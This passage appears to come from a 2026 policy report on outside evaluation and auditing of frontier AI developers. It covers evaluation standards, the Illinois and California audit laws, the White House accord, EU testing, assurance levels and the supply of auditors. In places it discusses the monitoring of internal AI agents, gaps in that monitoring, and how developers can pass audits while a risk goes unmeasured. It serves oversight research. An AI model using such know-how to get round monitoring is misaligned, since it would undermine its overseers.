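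The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test GPT-6 Astra, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and it ended up with only four, according to NPR. Readers know about the shortfall because SecureBio followed the standard on disclosure. But the standard did not get SecureBio more time, and OpenAI still had a biology assessment from a respected outsider.

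Anthropic's terms could be harder to reconcile with the standard. UA.News reports that Anthropic has three levels of outside assessor, and that SecureBio is at the lowest, where it needs permission to publish. Assessors at the middle level can publish without approval. Under SecureBio's principles, developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings, but Anthropic could still block those findings by refusing permission for the whole report. Anthropic may always give permission, but readers would be better protected if SecureBio could at least announce a refusal.

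Personal ties like those METR has disclosed are also difficult to remove. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered developers before. Banning everyone with such ties could leave an evaluator without enough qualified staff. It makes more sense to keep staff off assessments that involve their close friends or former teams, and to have someone without those ties review the conclusions.

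The AI Evaluator Forum has a milder version of the same problem, because evaluators are writing the rules that the Forum's members must follow. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Evaluators know what an evaluation requires, but they may be reluctant to set conditions that would make them lose access.

A common standard would have more influence if evaluators refused work that fell far short of it. An organisation that insists on 20 business days may lose the job to one that will accept four. If all the qualified biology evaluators insisted on 20, the developer would have to provide the time or release its model without an outside biology test and explain why. There are few such evaluators, so they could plausibly agree to this, though competition lawyers might object if the agreement also covered fees.

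## Audits required by law and by voluntary accord

Standards such as AEF-1 bind only the evaluators that adopt them, but governments can require developers to open their records to outsiders. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers, and California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors. The White House and six companies also signed an accord promising external audits. The European Union already had a code of practice for general-purpose AI that provides for outside testing.

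| Instrument | Who has duties | What outsiders examine | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted audit report | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the auditors it designates | Nothing, unless somebody commissions an audit | The criteria for auditors | The auditor can lose its designation |
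| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Nothing, unless somebody commissions an audit | A register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the authorities |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The models themselves | Summaries, where these help to manage a risk | Possible action under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Nothing that the accord requires | No penalty |

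### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue is therefore exempt. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

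The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists for part of the work.

The developer must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can make them read the material on its premises and limit the notes they take. In their report, the auditors must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and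 why, as far as it safely can.

An unfavourable audit does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The state attorney general can seek a fine if the developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

The act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escapes control. The audit therefore excludes bias, energy use and the treatment of data workers.

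### California regulates the auditors

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and methods for assessing risk, according to the final text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). Designated organisations must report on their methods and funding each year but need not report what they found at any company. The law also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

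Earlier drafts would have given developers a stronger reason to do so. Under one version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model caused harm, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless somebody proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, another draft included "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum, but lawmakers dropped those standards too.

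AB 1405 is stricter about who can do the work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the enacted version, which requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors can't offer or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but the enacted version omits this.

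SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the agency reads AB 1405 the same way, an organisation that only tests a model's knowledge of virology probably won't have to register. That would spare small research groups some paperwork, but the public would learn little from the register about who is good at measuring models.

### The White House accord and federal rules

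President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies promise four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

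The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's main clauses. An outside party is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This wording lets the company decide what is intended. If a company intends to monitor only half of its internal agents, its monitoring can operate as intended while the other half go unmonitored.

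Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. OpenAI could therefore present its four quite different agreements of November 2026 as fulfilling it.

The June executive order on voluntary testing is closer to a measurement programme. It asks developers to give the federal government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months later, the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged it to do so. A month is longer than most outside evaluators get, but the public can't judge the tests without knowing what they cover.

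Federal law could also replace the Illinois audits before they begin. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted in July. A House of Representatives draft, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, deals with catastrophic risks but has no legal force.

SB 315 lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois finds them substantially equivalent, and those federal rules must require independent audits. The accord is voluntary, so it would be hard to argue that it qualifies.

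### Outside testing in the European Union

The EU code is the only one of these instruments that requires new tests by outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes its requirement that signatories have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The requirement applies to models that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

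The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption is reasonable for a young field, but it means a shortage of evaluators leads to less testing, when it should be a reason to train more evaluators.

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far more serious threat to a large company than the Illinois fines.

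Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The amount of testing this allows will depend on how much time the experts can spare.

### How a company can pass an audit with a risk unmeasured

SB 315 requires compliance audits, which check whether a company did what it had promised or what the law required, rather than measurements of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers must describe how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose both the thresholds and the tests.

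Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each new model on biology questions and treat the score as a guide to chemical risks too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The company runs the tests, finds the model is below its threshold and releases it without extra safeguards. An auditor checks the scores, confirms that the right people approved the decision and reports that the company has substantially complied.

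Nobody has found out whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon, although the act lists chemical weapons among its catastrophic risks. The model might be much better at chemistry than at biology, and an honest, careful auditor could miss this.

It is at best unclear whether an auditor could fail a company for a poorly chosen test. The auditor might object that the framework ignores industry best practice, but the act only requires the company to describe its approach to best practice, and the auditor's recommendations concern compliance.

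A company can also fail an audit for reasons that have little to do with risk. For example, if it evaluated its models thoroughly but took 45 days to publish a major change to its framework, it would miss the act's 30-day deadline.

Compliance audits are still valuable, especially for a company's internal use of AI. If a company promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent, an auditor could compare that promise with the company's records and find gaps like the one before the Hugging Face attack. SB 315 requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use.

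A company can make its audits easier to pass by promising less. For example, it could replace "we monitor all internal agents", which is easy to disprove, with "we monitor agents where appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. Developers have to publish their frameworks and justify major changes, so critics could at least see when a company weakens a promise.

### Four levels of assurance

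*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes a more demanding system. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They want auditors to verify developers' claims and judge their practices against outside standards.

| | Present practice | Mature auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly public information and released products | Non-public records, model internals, training processes and staff interviews |
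| Subject | Usually a model | The whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions |
| Terms | Separate contracts that the public rarely sees | Standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor |
| Methods | Developers can influence timing, scope and publication | Auditors choose their own measures and can widen the scope |
| How long findings last | Often unclear | Findings lapse when the facts behind them change |
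| Supervision of auditors | Standards are only beginning to develop | A body with government backing can withdraw an auditor's accreditation |

The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), based on how much readers can rely on the conclusions. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

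Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two higher levels. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A company might claim that it monitors all of its internal agents. An auditor working at a low level might read the company's description of the monitoring system and ask questions. A better-informed auditor could compare the monitoring logs with other records and interview the engineers. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to show that no unrecorded agents were running on any of the company's chips, which is much harder.

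An Illinois audit could come close to AAL-2, because auditors get wide access and must examine the company's internal controls. But the act doesn't require them to run their own tests, so a less ambitious auditor could rely mostly on documents the company supplies. Audits are also only annual, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 alone. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between.

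Their scope is also broader. It would cover some social effects that severe-risk evaluators usually leave to others, such as addiction to AI and models that encourage self-harm.

### Whether there are enough auditors

When California was considering AB 1405 in 2025, a software trade group warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The field has since grown but is still small.

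The audits required by the Illinois act may not need many people. If seven developers are large enough for the act to cover, and each audit takes five people three months, the total is 105 person-months, or about nine people working full time for a year. Accountants and security auditors could do much of this work, since they already know how to check records and internal controls. If AI specialists did a third of it, about three of them would be needed full time.

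Measurement inside companies needs far more specialist time. Apollo Research is spending roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI on a few claims. The same effort at seven developers would take 700 person-weeks, or about 15 people for a year, which is a large share of METR's staff. There are probably enough people for the compliance audits of 2028 if accounting firms start training staff soon, but there are too few experienced evaluators to place some permanently at every large developer and still keep other measurements up to date.

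New demand could therefore slow research even if the number of audits is small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that such assessments may displace evaluators' other work. An audit firm with guaranteed fees can also offer higher and more secure pay than a non-profit that depends on donations. No law requires anyone to build day-long tasks, and few people know how, so METR would find it hard to replace two of them if they left to check compliance.

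### A lasting market or routine checks

The best argument for mandates is that they create steady demand. An evaluator that knows every large developer must buy an audit every year can hire permanent staff and train them. Neither grants nor invitations from developers offer that security. Auditors who return each year can also check whether a company has fixed the problems they found the year before.

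But an auditor that earns the same fee whatever it finds makes more money by finishing quickly. A firm that creates a new test for chemical risk spends more, and the developer, which chooses its auditor, may prefer a competitor with a standard checklist. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

Both effects are likely, which would produce a lasting market for routine checks. The standards that auditors follow will determine whether the market also supports measurement. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of these so far. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet and establish some, so they could shape the rules for their own audits. California's process is more open, because SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts as well as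 engineers from competing AI companies.

A rule could require auditors to list every catastrophic risk named in the law, with the date of the last independent measurement and the model tested. In the chemistry example, the entry would be blank. Filling in the list would take an auditor a few days, and funders and governments could use it to see where to pay for new tests.

Illinois could add such a rule. Its emergency management agency must report to lawmakers by 1 January 2029 on any changes it recommends to the act, although few audit reports may be available by then.
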